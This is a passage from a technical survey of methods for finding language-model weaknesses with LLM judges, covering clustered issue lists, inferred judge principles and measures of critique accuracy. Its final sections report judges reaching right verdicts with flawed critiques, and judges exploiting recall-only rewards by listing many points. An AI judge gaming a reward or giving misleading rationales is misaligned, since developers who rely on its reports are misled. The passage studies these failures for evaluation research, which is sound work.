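| Lack of specificity and completeness in responses (31.2%) | Lacks context-specific information (9.9%) |
| Omission of relevant links or references (9.2%) | Lacks specificity in technical details (6%) |
| Inaccurate or irrelevant information (8.6%) | Fails to mention unsupported features or limitations (5.1%) |
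| Failure to provide actionable insights or solutions (8.3%) | Inaccurate or fabricated information (2.6%) |

The percentages are shares of all answers. Like other tests, they show that Phi-4 is the better model, but they also show a developer that Mixtral's answers leave things out more often than they get things wrong.

However, the two main entries for Mixtral are hard to tell apart and may describe one large problem rather than two. Together they add up to 67.5%, but the judge flagged only 48.1% of the answers, so at least 19.4% of all answers must have both labels. That is well over half of the answers labeled "specificity and completeness".

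Comparing the columns is also risky because the tool built each list separately. Yehudai and colleagues treat missing links and the failure to provide actionable solutions as specific to Mixtral, but Phi-4's list includes "Does not directly answer the question", which could easily cover some of the same faults. To compare two models fairly, a developer would need to count the same issues for both.

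The numbers depend so heavily on the set-up that a developer could report problems in about half of Mixtral's answers or in nearly all of them. The 48.1% comes from a general prompt that leaves the judge to decide what matters. When the researchers gave the judge criteria for this kind of task, the flagged share rose to 81.5%. The judge now reported unsupported or speculative information in 31.8% of answers, a problem that the general prompt had largely missed. But answers that broke off abruptly, 3.5% of the total under the general prompt, no longer had their own entry in the list. When the researchers kept the task criteria but used an older IBM clustering method instead of the language model, the flagged share was 95.5%.

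The clustering method also affects how useful the names are. IBM's older method copies sentences from critiques almost word for word. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it produced the issue "The calculation in step 7 is incorrect" and assigned it to 11.2% of Mixtral's answers, most of which are unlikely to have gone wrong at exactly that step. The language models wrote broader names that fit many cases, such as "Calculation errors or inaccuracies". Some practitioners who tried the tool still found its descriptions vague.

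Even the order of the issues can be unstable. Two tables in the paper list the same nine GSM8K issues for Mixtral. In one, calculation errors are the most common issue, affecting 13.2% of answers; in the other, they affect 7.4% and rank just behind misunderstood problem statements. Yehudai and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. A developer deciding whether to give the model a calculator or work on its reading could choose differently depending on which table they used.

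### Building the list one failure at a time

Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge*, use a procedure closer to how a person might sort a pile of failed answers. They start with answers that did badly on the task's own metric and handle them one by one:

1. Give a language model the prompt, the correct answer, the failed answer and any documents that the tested model had retrieved.
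2. Ask for the single most important issue, in one or two sentences.
3. Show a language model this description with the list so far, and ask whether it fits an existing issue type.
4. If it does, add 1 to that type's count. If it doesn't, have the model write a name and description for a new type, with a count of 1.

The counts stay consistent with the list because each failure adds exactly 1 to the count of one type. But the result may depend on the order of the failures, because a broad type that the model creates early can include later faults that would otherwise have had their own types.

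To test the explanations, the researchers wrote their own for 297 failures from 12 datasets, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each machine explanation matched the human one. In a trial of 50 cases, strong models agreed with a person on this task 85% to 90% of the time. Explanations from Qwen-2.5-32B matched the human ones in 68.7% of cases, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o, 65.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 30.7% for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters.

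The results behind those averages varied widely by task. GPT-4o matched 94.1% of the human explanations on the task of turning pizza orders into structured commands, but only 19.0% on questions from a lifestyle forum. The researchers also left out answers with several faults, answers whose reference seemed wrong, and subjects they didn't know well enough to judge. A developer would encounter all of these among a model's real failures. Newer models would probably do better, but the cases the 2025 models got wrong show what to look for.

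In one case, the metric required the correct name to appear somewhere in the answer. The model had written the name in English while the reference was in Russian, so the metric found no match. GPT-4o attributed the failure to extra information in the answer, but added text can't remove a match. In another case, the question was ambiguous and both the answer and the reference were reasonable, but GPT-4o criticized the answer for lacking the reference's exact term. An issue list would count both as weaknesses of the model, although the causes were a crude metric and an unclear question.

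In a third, less clear-cut example, the tested model hit its length limit and stopped mid-answer. GPT-4o correctly described the answer as incomplete but didn't mention the limit, which the developer needs to know about and can quickly change. Yehudai and colleagues acknowledge that CLEAR has the same shortcoming. It can count factual errors without distinguishing whether they came from a lack of knowledge, a failed document search or poor reasoning.

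Chirkova and colleagues also compared the groups that the models formed with their own. The Rand index (RI) is the share of all pairs of failures that two groupings treat alike, by putting the pair either together or apart. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) allows for agreement by chance:

ARI = (RI − expected RI) / (1 − expected RI)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Suppose a person sorts four failures into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and a model sorts them into {1, 2, 3} and {4}. They agree on whether two failures belong together for three of the six pairs, so the unadjusted Rand index (RI) is 0.5. Random groupings of the same sizes would also average 0.5, so ARI is 0.

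With the one-by-one procedure, GPT-4o scored 0.73 on synthetic data but only 0.14 on the real failures. GPT-4o had produced the synthetic data by rewording a fixed set of issues many times, and recognizing rewordings is much easier than deciding which real faults belong together. The lower score also reflects wrong explanations, since GPT-4o had written the descriptions that the models sorted. But they can't be the whole cause, because on school maths GPT-4o explained 88.2% of failures correctly and the grouping still scored 0.04, though with only 17 cases.

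Other ways of grouping did little better. GPT-4o scored 0.15 on the real data when given all the descriptions in a single prompt, and its score on synthetic data fell from 1 to 0.05 as the number of items rose from 100 to 1,000. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, scored 0.05 on the real data.

Some of this disagreement is harmless. For the pizza orders, the procedure merged the human categories "Wrong topping" and "Wrong variables" into "Entity Mislabeling", which is defensible. But because categories can be merged like this, a count of 12 for an issue depends partly on how broadly a model defined that issue.

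### ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas

A fixed set of categories would at least make counts comparable between models. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ErrorMap, a method for deriving categories from failures, and ErrorAtlas, a fixed set derived with that method.

For each wrong answer, an analyst model receives the prompt, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, marks how well the wrong answer meets each requirement, and quotes the relevant passages. It then identifies the first major error, because later mistakes often follow from it, and gives that error a short label.

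A language model proposes a set of categories from one batch of labels, revises the set as it reads more batches, and checks the final version for overlap. It then assigns each label to the single best category. Repeating the process within a category produces subcategories.

To make ErrorAtlas, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues took about a tenth of the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets, which gave them roughly 7,000. The datasets cover general knowledge, maths, medicine, tables, coding and the use of software tools. The result has 17 categories, and these are the most frequent:

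| Category | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing required element | 15.6% |
| Specification misinterpretation | 11.5% |
| Logical reasoning error | 9.1% |
| Incorrect identification | 9.0% |
| Computation error | 8.5% |

An example of a missing element comes from a maths problem that asks for every solution of a³ + b³ + c³ = 2001 in positive whole numbers. The three solutions are the numbers 10, 10 and 1 in each possible order. The model found all three in its working but gave only one as its final answer. A benchmark would record this as a maths failure, the same as if the model had found none of them.

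Ashury-Tahan and colleagues make a similar point about MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three difficult tests meant in large part to measure reasoning. They estimate that about 44% of the errors on these tests have little to do with reasoning. Half of these errors are in computation, so a reader who considers careful calculation part of mathematical reasoning would arrive at a much lower figure.

Because the categories are fixed, a developer can use them to compare versions of a model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 4.8% higher on average than Gemini 1.5 Flash on a group of general tests, and the breakdown by category showed that Pro made far fewer computation errors and left fewer gaps in its reasoning. A user who needs little calculation might reasonably choose Flash, which is cheaper.

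The validation figures look strong. The categories covered 95.2% of the sampled failures. A second model, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 91.1% of the individual analyses on average and confirmed the assigned category 92% of the time.

That 92% comes from an easy test. Qwen was given the assigned category and another chosen at random, and picked the one that fit better, so guessing would score 50%. The hard choices are between similar categories, such as "missing required element" and "incomplete reasoning", but with 17 categories, a random alternative will seldom be the most similar one. The 91.1% has a different weakness. Qwen judged whether an analysis correctly explained the error, and models tend to approve explanations that sound plausible.

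Human checks gave more mixed results. The researchers reworded the analyst's instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand. In 45% of pairs, one label expressed part of the other, and in another 30% the labels differed only in how specific they were. In the remaining 25%, the labels named different errors, so rewording the instructions can change the diagnosis.

The method reproduced 88% of the original categories when the researchers used a larger sample and reworded the instructions, but only 52% when they used a smaller model and half the original sample. Every category from the smaller run had a counterpart in the original list, but others were missing, including factual errors. A developer using a small model on a few hundred failures might conclude that factual errors weren't a problem.

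### Faults that aren't there

Every system so far depends on someone correctly identifying the failures. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026), researchers tested a model on 1,500 cases involving repairs and read all 81 answers that a judge had scored low. A substantial fraction weren't failures and differed from the reference only in wording or in how much detail they gave about the repair.

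False alarms distort the rarer issues most. Suppose 20 of 1,000 answers really contain an invented fact, and the judge catches all 20 but also wrongly accuses 5% of the rest. It will report 69 invented facts, and 49 of them will be false. (Developers can correct such counts if people check a sample of the answers.)

Faults in the test itself are harder to notice because they affect every model. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 sort the errors that 12 models made on maths word problems in 11 languages. One category, "compositional collapse", covered errors in which a model identifies a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it.

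In one problem, all 702 of a man's puppies have spots, so the correct answer is 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", which changes the answer to 11%. None of the 12 models gave the reference answer in either language. Human reviewers examined 32 of these wrong answers, including some to a variant of the problem with the same defect. Claude had attributed 27 of them to compositional collapse, while one set of native speakers found it in 4 and another in 8.

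One native speaker noted, without being asked, that the text didn't mention spots. The issue list alone would have shown a striking weakness in Bengali reasoning.

### Categories that overlap

Beesetty's study also shows that results can depend heavily on giving each failure only one label. Besides compositional collapse, the categories included "reasoning drift", in which the early steps are right but a later one introduces an error that spreads. The two are easy to confuse, since a model that drops part of a problem halfway through has arguably done both. Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% showed evidence of more than one category, nearly always these two.

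A program settled these cases by testing the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Collapse was the most common failure for all 12 models when the program tested for it first, but drift was the most common for 11 of them when the program started with drift. Across the six possible orders, the share of failures due to collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, even though the underlying judgments stayed the same.

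ErrorMap and LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge don't use a fixed order of tests, but they also reduce each failure to one issue. A model chooses that issue, and nobody can rearrange its judgment as they could a list of tests. In an example from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, a model writes that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome. This could count as a false fact or as confusion about what different molecules do. CLEAR avoids the forced choice by allowing several labels for each answer, but its counts overlap as a result.

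Beesetty recommends reporting how often labels occur together and repeating the count with the order changed. Both take little extra work because they reuse judgments the developer already has.

### Changing the judge or its instructions

A judge can be right about which answers failed and unreliable about why. Beesetty had native speakers review 179 answers and measured their agreement with Claude by Cohen's kappa (κ), which like the adjusted Rand index discounts agreement by chance:

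κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases on which the two agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. They agreed almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (κ = 0.932). They agreed on whether a wrong answer showed compositional collapse in 50.7% of 142 cases, against 45.7% expected by chance, which gives a κ of only 0.093.

Native speakers largely agreed with each other about the category, but not with the model. When a second group of them reviewed the same answers, κ between the two groups was 0.659 on the cases where both gave a definite label. This suggests that the disagreement with the model isn't explained by the category being too vague to apply consistently.

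The main cause was the instructions. Claude's original prompt defined the category more broadly, so that it also covered details the model had invented. The prompt also lacked the example that the human reviewers had seen and gave no option to answer "unclear". When Beesetty gave Claude the reviewers' instructions, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636 on the same 106 cases. This doesn't show that the reviewers' narrower reading was right, since they had all seen the same example and it may have led them to that reading. But it does mean that a developer can get a very different count from the same judge by rewriting a paragraph. Comparing a few dozen of the judge's labels with those of two people, instead of one, would show whether the category or the prompt needs work.

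Checking Claude's judgments against a second model is weaker than checking them against native speakers. Given Claude's original prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with Claude more than with the native speakers, so a developer who compared only the two models might have taken their shared misreading as evidence that Claude was right.

The same caution applies to *GRACE* (2026), a test of step-by-step reasoning over supplied text. Its eight error categories come from critiques by a single model, Qwen3.5-27B. To check whether the categories reflected only Qwen's way of describing errors, the researchers had Gemma-4-31B critique the same steps and assigned each critique to the nearest existing cluster. The average similarity was 0.849, where 1 is the closest possible match. This suggests that the two models describe errors in similar terms, but it doesn't show that they would find the same error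 in the same step, or that either would be right.

### Including the answers that passed

CLEAR, LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge and ErrorMap derive their issues only from failed answers. This saves computation but brings back a milder form of the base-rate problem. If critiques of failed answers often mention unnecessary detail, the developer can't tell whether passed answers contain just as much of it.

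Several methods use both kinds of answer. *SkillVerse* (Tian and Sun, 2025) uses a judge to critique a model's answers, then breaks the critiques into single judgments and arranges these in a tree from broad skills to narrow ones. Each branch has a success rate, so a skill that comes up often but that the model usually performs well doesn't look like a weakness. Tian and Sun report a 55% success rate at using the tree to predict weaknesses not yet observed.

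*EvalTree* (2025) uses no critiques. It builds a tree of the capabilities that a benchmark's prompts test, links each branch to its prompts, and measures the model's performance on all of them. This gives a proper rate for each capability, unaffected by a judge's habits of description. Yehudai and colleagues and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues both point out the disadvantage that the tree describes the questions and not the mistakes. A low score on differential equations doesn't show whether the model misread them, chose the wrong method or made an arithmetic error, and a fault that occurs across many subjects may not stand out in any branch.

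*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a method for comparing two models that nearly fixes Liu and colleagues' proposal. For every prompt, a language model lists the differences between the two models' answers, regardless of which answer is better. The method then clusters the differences, summarizes each cluster in a sentence, and states which model shows the pattern more. Each result has the form "Model A does X more than Model B", so the developer still has to decide whether X is a weakness.

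A developer who already has an issue list could also have a judge check every answer against it, including those that passed. With 1,000 answers and ten issues, that takes 10,000 calls if the judge makes each check separately, while CLEAR needs about 2,000 to summarize and match the critiques. The developer could then compare how common each issue is in failed and passed answers, which isn't possible with a list of failures alone. If unnecessary detail appears in 30% of failed answers and 30% of passed ones, cutting it may make the answers more pleasant to read but probably won't make many more of them pass.

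## Working out a judge's principles from its verdicts

Issue lists depend on what the judge writes, but researchers can also infer a judge's principles from the answers it chooses alone. If a judge picks the longer answer in 90 of 100 comparisons, the principle "prefer longer answers" predicts its verdicts well, even if its critiques never mention length.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for automatically finding the principles behind a set of judgments. This reverses Constitutional AI, which starts from a handwritten list of principles called a constitution. The method could be applied to a judge model's verdicts, but Findeis and colleagues tested it on people's choices and on artificial data.

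### From choices to principles

The aim is to find a list c, with at most n principles, that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. The measure is reconstruction accuracy:

accuracy(c) = choices the model reproduces using c / all choices

The method has five steps:

1. Propose: a language model reads two answers, learns which one won, and suggests short rules that might explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". A second prompt asks for rules that pick out bad answers, because a single prompt rarely produced both kinds.
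2. Cluster: an algorithm groups rules with similar meanings.
3. Sample: the method keeps one rule from each group, chosen at random.
4. Test: a model applies each remaining rule to every pair and votes for A, for B, or for "not applicable".
5. Filter: the method drops rules that don't help to predict the choices, and those that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by right votes minus wrong votes and keeps the top n, usually five.

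Suppose a rule about politeness applies to 40 of 100 pairs and picks the real winner in 30 of them. It scores 30 − 10 = 20. A rule that applies to only 8 pairs is dropped, even if it is right every time.

A model then receives the finished list and chooses between the answers in each pair, without seeing the original choices.

Testing and filtering matter most. When Findeis and colleagues replaced these two steps with a random selection of rules, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 51.7% on one artificial dataset. Language models can easily suggest a plausible reason for a single choice, but many of those reasons evidently fail to predict other choices. A critique that fits its own verdict could also fail to predict other verdicts.

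### How well the principles reproduce the choices

The table gives reconstruction accuracy in percent, averaged over six runs. Guessing would score 50. GPT-3.5 Turbo made the choices for the artificial data and GPT-4o made the rest.

| Choices to reproduce | Without principles | With inferred principles |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, arbitrary tastes | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Artificial, ordinary tastes | 100.0 | 92.2 |
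| Artificial, ordinary tastes reversed | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| AlpacaEval | 72.6 | 68.5 |
| AlpacaEval, reversed | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, user A | 83.3 | 93.1 |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 88.9 | 94.4 |
| PRISM, group A | 58.3 | 77.2 |
| PRISM, group B | 57.1 | 61.5 |

Each artificial dataset has 30 pairs built from three known rules. Some rules are arbitrary, such as preferring cats to dogs, and others are ordinary, such as preferring truthful answers to false ones. The inferred principles often closely matched these rules, so the method can recover simple principles when they exist.

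AlpacaEval contains people's choices between answers to general instructions. It is the only dataset in the table where Findeis and colleagues tested the principles on new choices. They inferred the principles from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. GPT-4o did slightly better without the principles, because it already shared most of these people's preferences. The 68.5% is therefore weak evidence that the principles explain people's choices.

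The reversed version, which swaps every winner and loser, is a harder test. The principles raised accuracy on it from 26.9% to 66.4%. They also beat PairRM, a small preference model that reached 38.5% after further training on the same choices. But asking GPT-4o to choose without principles and then reversing every choice, a much cruder method, scored 72.3%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may make the model take on an "opposite persona", even for pairs that the principles don't cover. Much of the gain may come from what is in effect a single instruction to prefer the worse answer.

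The results for individuals and groups are less reliable. The two Chatbot Arena users made only 12 and 9 choices, so user A's gain amounts to about one extra correct choice and user B's to half of one. Each user's principles did worse on the other user's choices, which suggests that the principles reflected individual preferences, but three principles can fit so few choices partly by luck.

Findeis and colleagues used PRISM, a collection of ratings from people in many countries, to investigate why people born in one region ranked the model Mistral-7b unusually high. They took 30 pairs in which this group had preferred Mistral's answer, and the principles inferred from them favored concise answers. Conciseness may explain the high ranking, but because Mistral won every pair, any rule that selected answers in its style would have reproduced the choices, whether or not people liked that style.

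### Two explanations for the same verdicts

If a model can predict a judge's new verdicts well from inferred principles, those principles contain enough information for that particular model to do so, but the judge may not have used them. Findeis and colleagues make no causal claim, and they warn that quite different lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well.

An invented example shows how easily this can happen. A judge compares two answers to each of four health questions, starting with the earlier question about lunchtime walks. The last four columns show which answer each principle favors, with a dash where it favors neither.

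| Question | Verdict | States the limits of the evidence | Adds no facts | Is longer | Contains no numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunchtime walks | A | A | A | A | A |
| Coffee and memory | B | B | – | B | – |
| Screens and eyesight | A | – | A | – | A |
| Cold showers | B | B | – | B | B |

"States the limits of the evidence" and "adds no facts" together reproduce all four verdicts, as do "is longer" and "contains no numbers" together. This is unsurprising, since caveats make an answer longer and invented facts are often numbers. Even the original pair about walks fits "is longer", because Answer A has 27 words and the other answer has 26.

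A developer who found only the first two principles would think the judge was careful about evidence. To tell the explanations apart, the developer needs a pair of answers for which they predict different verdicts, such as a brief answer with a caveat and a longer one that overclaims, with no numbers or added facts in either. If the judge picks the longer answer, that rules out the first explanation. The second is still possible, but so is any other that predicts the same five verdicts.

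Inferred principles can still be useful as warnings. In three of six runs on AlpacaEval, the method produced principles favoring wordy or redundant answers. The human annotators probably didn't mean to reward padding, but a model trained on their choices could learn to produce it.

### Why a list of principles isn't a decision rule

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), including Findeis, object in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a list of principles leaves out how to combine them. If one principle favors the accurate answer and another the brief one, the model that applies the list has to choose between them, and its reasons are as hidden as the original judge's.

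One test applied the same principles in different ways, using six language models and choices from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. In one version, a language model read the whole list of principles and chose an answer. In another, a model voted separately on each principle, and the answer with more votes won. The two methods chose the same answer only 73.4% of the time. Reading the whole list was more accurate, at 64.5% against 60.7% for the majority vote, probably because the model could draw on its own preferences where the principles were vague or did not cover the case. Some of the accuracy therefore comes from the model rather than the principles.

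The meaning of a principle also varies between models. When two models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they agreed on which answer it favored 72.2% of the time. Repeated runs of a single model agreed 80.5% of the time, so random variation explains only part of the disagreement between models.

Clifford and colleagues also give a real example of two lists that fit equally well. Using PRISM, they inferred one list with DeepSeek v3.1 and another with GPT-4o-mini. Each model then applied its own list to new choices, with accuracies of 65.7% and 66.0%. DeepSeek's list includes expressing understanding of the user's concern and attending to relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's includes inviting the user to elaborate and giving advice on cash flow. The researchers picked these lists because their accuracies were close, so the example shows that such cases exist but not how common they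 are. Many of the principles also apply to very few pairs, so the models make many choices with little guidance from the lists.

The proposed remedy, ICAI+, improves the principles before they are combined. It discards poor candidates early and has a model rewrite mediocre ones using examples where they succeeded and failed. The new principles often contain exceptions. For example, one favors specific details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format".

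| | Original principles | ICAI+ principles |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, language model applies the list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy, majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between the two | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between models on a principle's vote | 72.2% | 73.0% |

The most useful change is that the majority vote now does nearly as well as the language model. A reader can recount the votes behind any prediction, though a model still produces each vote. But the better principles barely improved the language model's accuracy, and different models still interpreted them differently.

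Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree, which checks one principle at a time, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints to reproduce a majority vote over an odd number d of principles. For 29 principles that is 16,384, far too many to read. They also recommend that researchers name the models that proposed and applied the principles, and have people inspect the pairs whose result changes with a different model or voting rule. That seems sensible for judge models too, since different judges can apply the same published rubric differently.

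### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

Inverse Constitutional AI can only find principles that a language model proposes. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) first look for patterns in the answers, then put them into words. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complex data using a few active features at a time. Researchers often use these networks to study a language model's internal activity, but here the network analyzes the text of the answers.

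An embedding model turns each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Movva and colleagues subtract one answer's numbers from the other's, and the autoencoder learns to describe the difference using 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a description, such as "uses emojis". Another model then applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results match the feature's values well enough.

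The last step estimates how each feature relates to the choices:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is positive if the feature is stronger in A and negative if it is stronger in B, ℓ is the difference in length, and σ converts the total into a probability. If β is positive, answers with the feature tend to win after allowing for length.

Across seven datasets, the autoencoder's features achieved about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. They also showed that Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against refusals, even though many of the refused requests were harmful. Refusing lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Inverse Constitutional AI, an older method, did not find this pattern. Across five datasets, 43 of the autoencoder's 50 leading features were statistically significant predictors of the choices, compared with 28 of 50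 for Inverse Constitutional AI, which did at least as well on one dataset.

The approach has a serious gap as a way of checking a judge, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues therefore removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as those on maths and coding. A judge that based its verdicts mainly on accuracy might appear to base them on tone and formatting.

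The features are also only correlated with the verdicts, and their descriptions can mislead. In one dataset, people strongly disfavored answers that mentioned environmental sustainability. The examples suggest this was because the subject had little to do with their questions, not because they were hostile to it.

Examining a judge's internal activity doesn't by itself show what caused its verdicts. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) used small classifiers to recover information about human preferences from judges' internal activity, sometimes when the judge's verdict was wrong. Whether the judges used that information to reach their verdicts remains an open question.

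### Checking stated principles against inferred ones

Suppose a judge's written principles regularly give accuracy the most weight and never mention length. A developer could measure the accuracy and length of the answers in each pair and estimate how much each quality contributes to the verdicts. If length strongly predicts the verdicts even when accuracy is equal, the written principles probably leave something out. The developer could then change only the answers' length and run the judge again, much as cue experiments do with irrelevant labels.

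In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) inferred the principles of 21 judge models from their verdicts. Each judge compared pairs of answers overall and, separately, on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. The researchers then fitted weights that best predicted each judge's overall verdicts from its attribute judgments. The weights predicted about 82% of verdicts and were stable across different halves of the data, but they differed considerably between judges. For Gemma-3-27B, for example, empathy had a larger weight than correctness. Cao and colleagues stress that the weights describe behavior and not internal computation. A judge might also call an answer clearer because it already prefers it.

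No published study appears to compare a judge model's written principles with principles inferred from its verdicts. The closest comparisons involve people. Movva and colleagues found that 60.4% of people's written reasons for their choices matched at least one of the features active in that pair of answers, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. This shows that people often mentioned real differences between the answers, but not that those differences determined their choices.

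Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used PRISM to compare what 1,396 people said they valued with how they rated answers. Whether the two matched depended on how each attribute was measured. People who gave an attribute such as factuality high priority tended to favor models that other people considered strong on it, but not answers that scored higher on simple text measures meant to capture it. A mismatch between a judge's stated and inferred principles could likewise mean that the developer measured an attribute such as accuracy badly.

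An experiment by Cao and colleagues suggests that a mismatch can occur even when the principles help. They gave four judges a rubric of the six attributes most important for predicting a set of reference verdicts. All four became more accurate. The weights inferred for three of them also moved closer to those that best predicted the reference verdicts, but the weights for the smallest, Qwen3.5-4B, moved further away.

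## Whether the critiques are correct

Anyone who reads critiques to find a model's faults needs the critiques to be correct, and accurate verdicts don't guarantee that.

### Why right verdicts can hide wrong critiques

A judge that compares two answers will guess right half the time. Suppose it finds a sound reason, and so the right verdict, in a share c of its comparisons and guesses in the rest. Its accuracy a, and the share f of its right verdicts that are lucky, are then:

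- a = c + (1 − c) / 2
- f = (1 − a) / a

If c is 0.5, the judge gets 75% of its verdicts right, and a third of those are lucky guesses. Luck matters far less when there are many possible answers. If a model can solve half of a set of maths problems and guesses a whole number from 1 to 1,000 for the rest, only about 0.1% of its right answers are lucky guesses.

DeepSeek-GRM and many later judges learn from a reward that depends only on the verdict, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-reasoned judgment. Developers who train models on maths can reduce this problem by removing multiple-choice questions or rewriting them so that the model has to supply the answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that developers cannot rewrite a choice between two answers in this way.

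A January 2026 study measured how often right verdicts come with flawed reasoning, using maths problems and HelpSteer3, a set of paired answers with people's explanations of which they preferred. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each maths solution with a correct one, and each judge's critique with the human explanation. On the maths problems, right answers very rarely came with invalid working. On HelpSteer3, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's own right verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

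Pure guessing would produce somewhat lower figures. Gemini's accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 82.1% and Claude's was 80.4%, so by the formula about 22% and 24% of their right verdicts would be lucky guesses. One likely reason for the gap is that a judge without a sound reason seldom picks at random. It may choose by length or layout, and if better answers also tend to be longer, picking the longer one will be right more than half the time. Some critiques may also have been valid but different from the human one.

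In one of the published examples, a user asked for the main causes of the French Revolution. The judge chose the right answer, but for its structure, and wrote that both answers were factually correct. The human reviewer had objected that the losing answer wrongly blamed the revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weakness. A developer who relied on the judge's critique would work on how the model structures its answers and not on its historical accuracy.

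### Precision, recall and corrected answers

Researchers often measure the truth of a critique by precision and its coverage by recall. MetaCritique, a method from 2024, splits a critique into single claims and does the same with a reference critique:

- precision = true claims in the critique / all claims in the critique
- recall = reference claims that the critique covers / all reference claims

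For the question about lunchtime walks, a reference critique might make five points:

1. Answer A says that the survey can't show cause.
2. Answer A offers another explanation.
3. Answer B treats the survey as proof.
4. Answer B's twenty minutes appear nowhere in the prompt.
5. Answer B's promise of a difference within a week appears nowhere in the prompt.

Suppose the judge writes: "Answer A says that the survey can't show cause, and offers another explanation. Answer B calls the survey proof. Its twenty minutes come from the survey." Three of the four claims are true, so precision is 3/4. The critique covers three of the five reference points, so recall is 3/5.

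Wang, Wang and colleagues warn that when recall is the only training reward, judges tend to exploit it, presumably by raising as many points as they can. The usual remedy is F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R) and is low if either is low.

Li and colleagues use a version called Keypoint-F1 in EnGRICH, their training method from October 2026. A model checks the critique against a list of key points and labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. "Missing" includes points that the critique covers only in part, and "incorrect" means that the critique contradicts the point. If m, u and e are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points, then:

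- P = m / (m + e)
- R = m / (m + u + e)
- Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The critique about walks matches three points, omits the one about the week and gets the twenty minutes wrong. Its score is (2 × 3) / (2 × 3 + 1 + 2 × 1) = 6/9, or 0.67. If the judge had not mentioned the twenty minutes, the score would be 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement lowers the score more than an omission does.

This holds only for statements about the listed points. If the judge falsely added that Answer B misstates the number of workers, Keypoint-F1 would still be 0.67 because no listed point concerns that number. MetaCritique's precision would fall from 3/4 to 3/5. A critique with a high Keypoint-F1 can therefore still contain invented faults.

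RealCritic, a benchmark from 2025, instead counts a critique as good if it leads to a correct answer. CriticBench, from 2024, tests whether models can answer, critique and correct the same kinds of problem. Testing the correction removes the need for a reference critique, but it works best where a program can check the new answer. A strong model may also ignore a bad critique and solve the problem unaided.

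### How often judges find the reasons that people give

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, measured how many of people's reasons a judge finds. GPT-5 split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into single reasons and removed vague ones. Each judge then listed its five most important reasons, and another model scored how well each of these matched each human reason, from 0 to 1. A judge's reason could count towards only one human reason, so a broad remark could not match several at once. The resulting measure, rationale consistency, is a form of recall:

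rationale consistency = average of (total score of the best matching / number of human reasons)

One user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips that mentioned playing in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The human reviewer preferred Answer B and made four points. Answer A left out the game's name, used hashtags and ran over 100 characters, while Answer B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. Of the reasons o3 gave, three matched the reviewer's, for a score of 0.75. Its smaller relative, o3-mini, praised B's emoji, clear labels and mention of the limit, and scored 0. (The user hadn't said that the limit was in characters, so even the reviewer's point about length depends on an interpretation.)

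The pattern held over the whole test. The two models' verdicts were about equally accurate, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of the 19 models tested reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, used a less demanding test. A grading model identifies the decisive reasons in a reference critique and decides whether the judge's critique names them. Lai and colleagues call a right verdict without those reasons "spurious correctness", and measure it as a share of all right verdicts. These are some of their results on HelpSteer3:

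| Judge | Right verdicts | Flawed critiques among right verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 40.0% |
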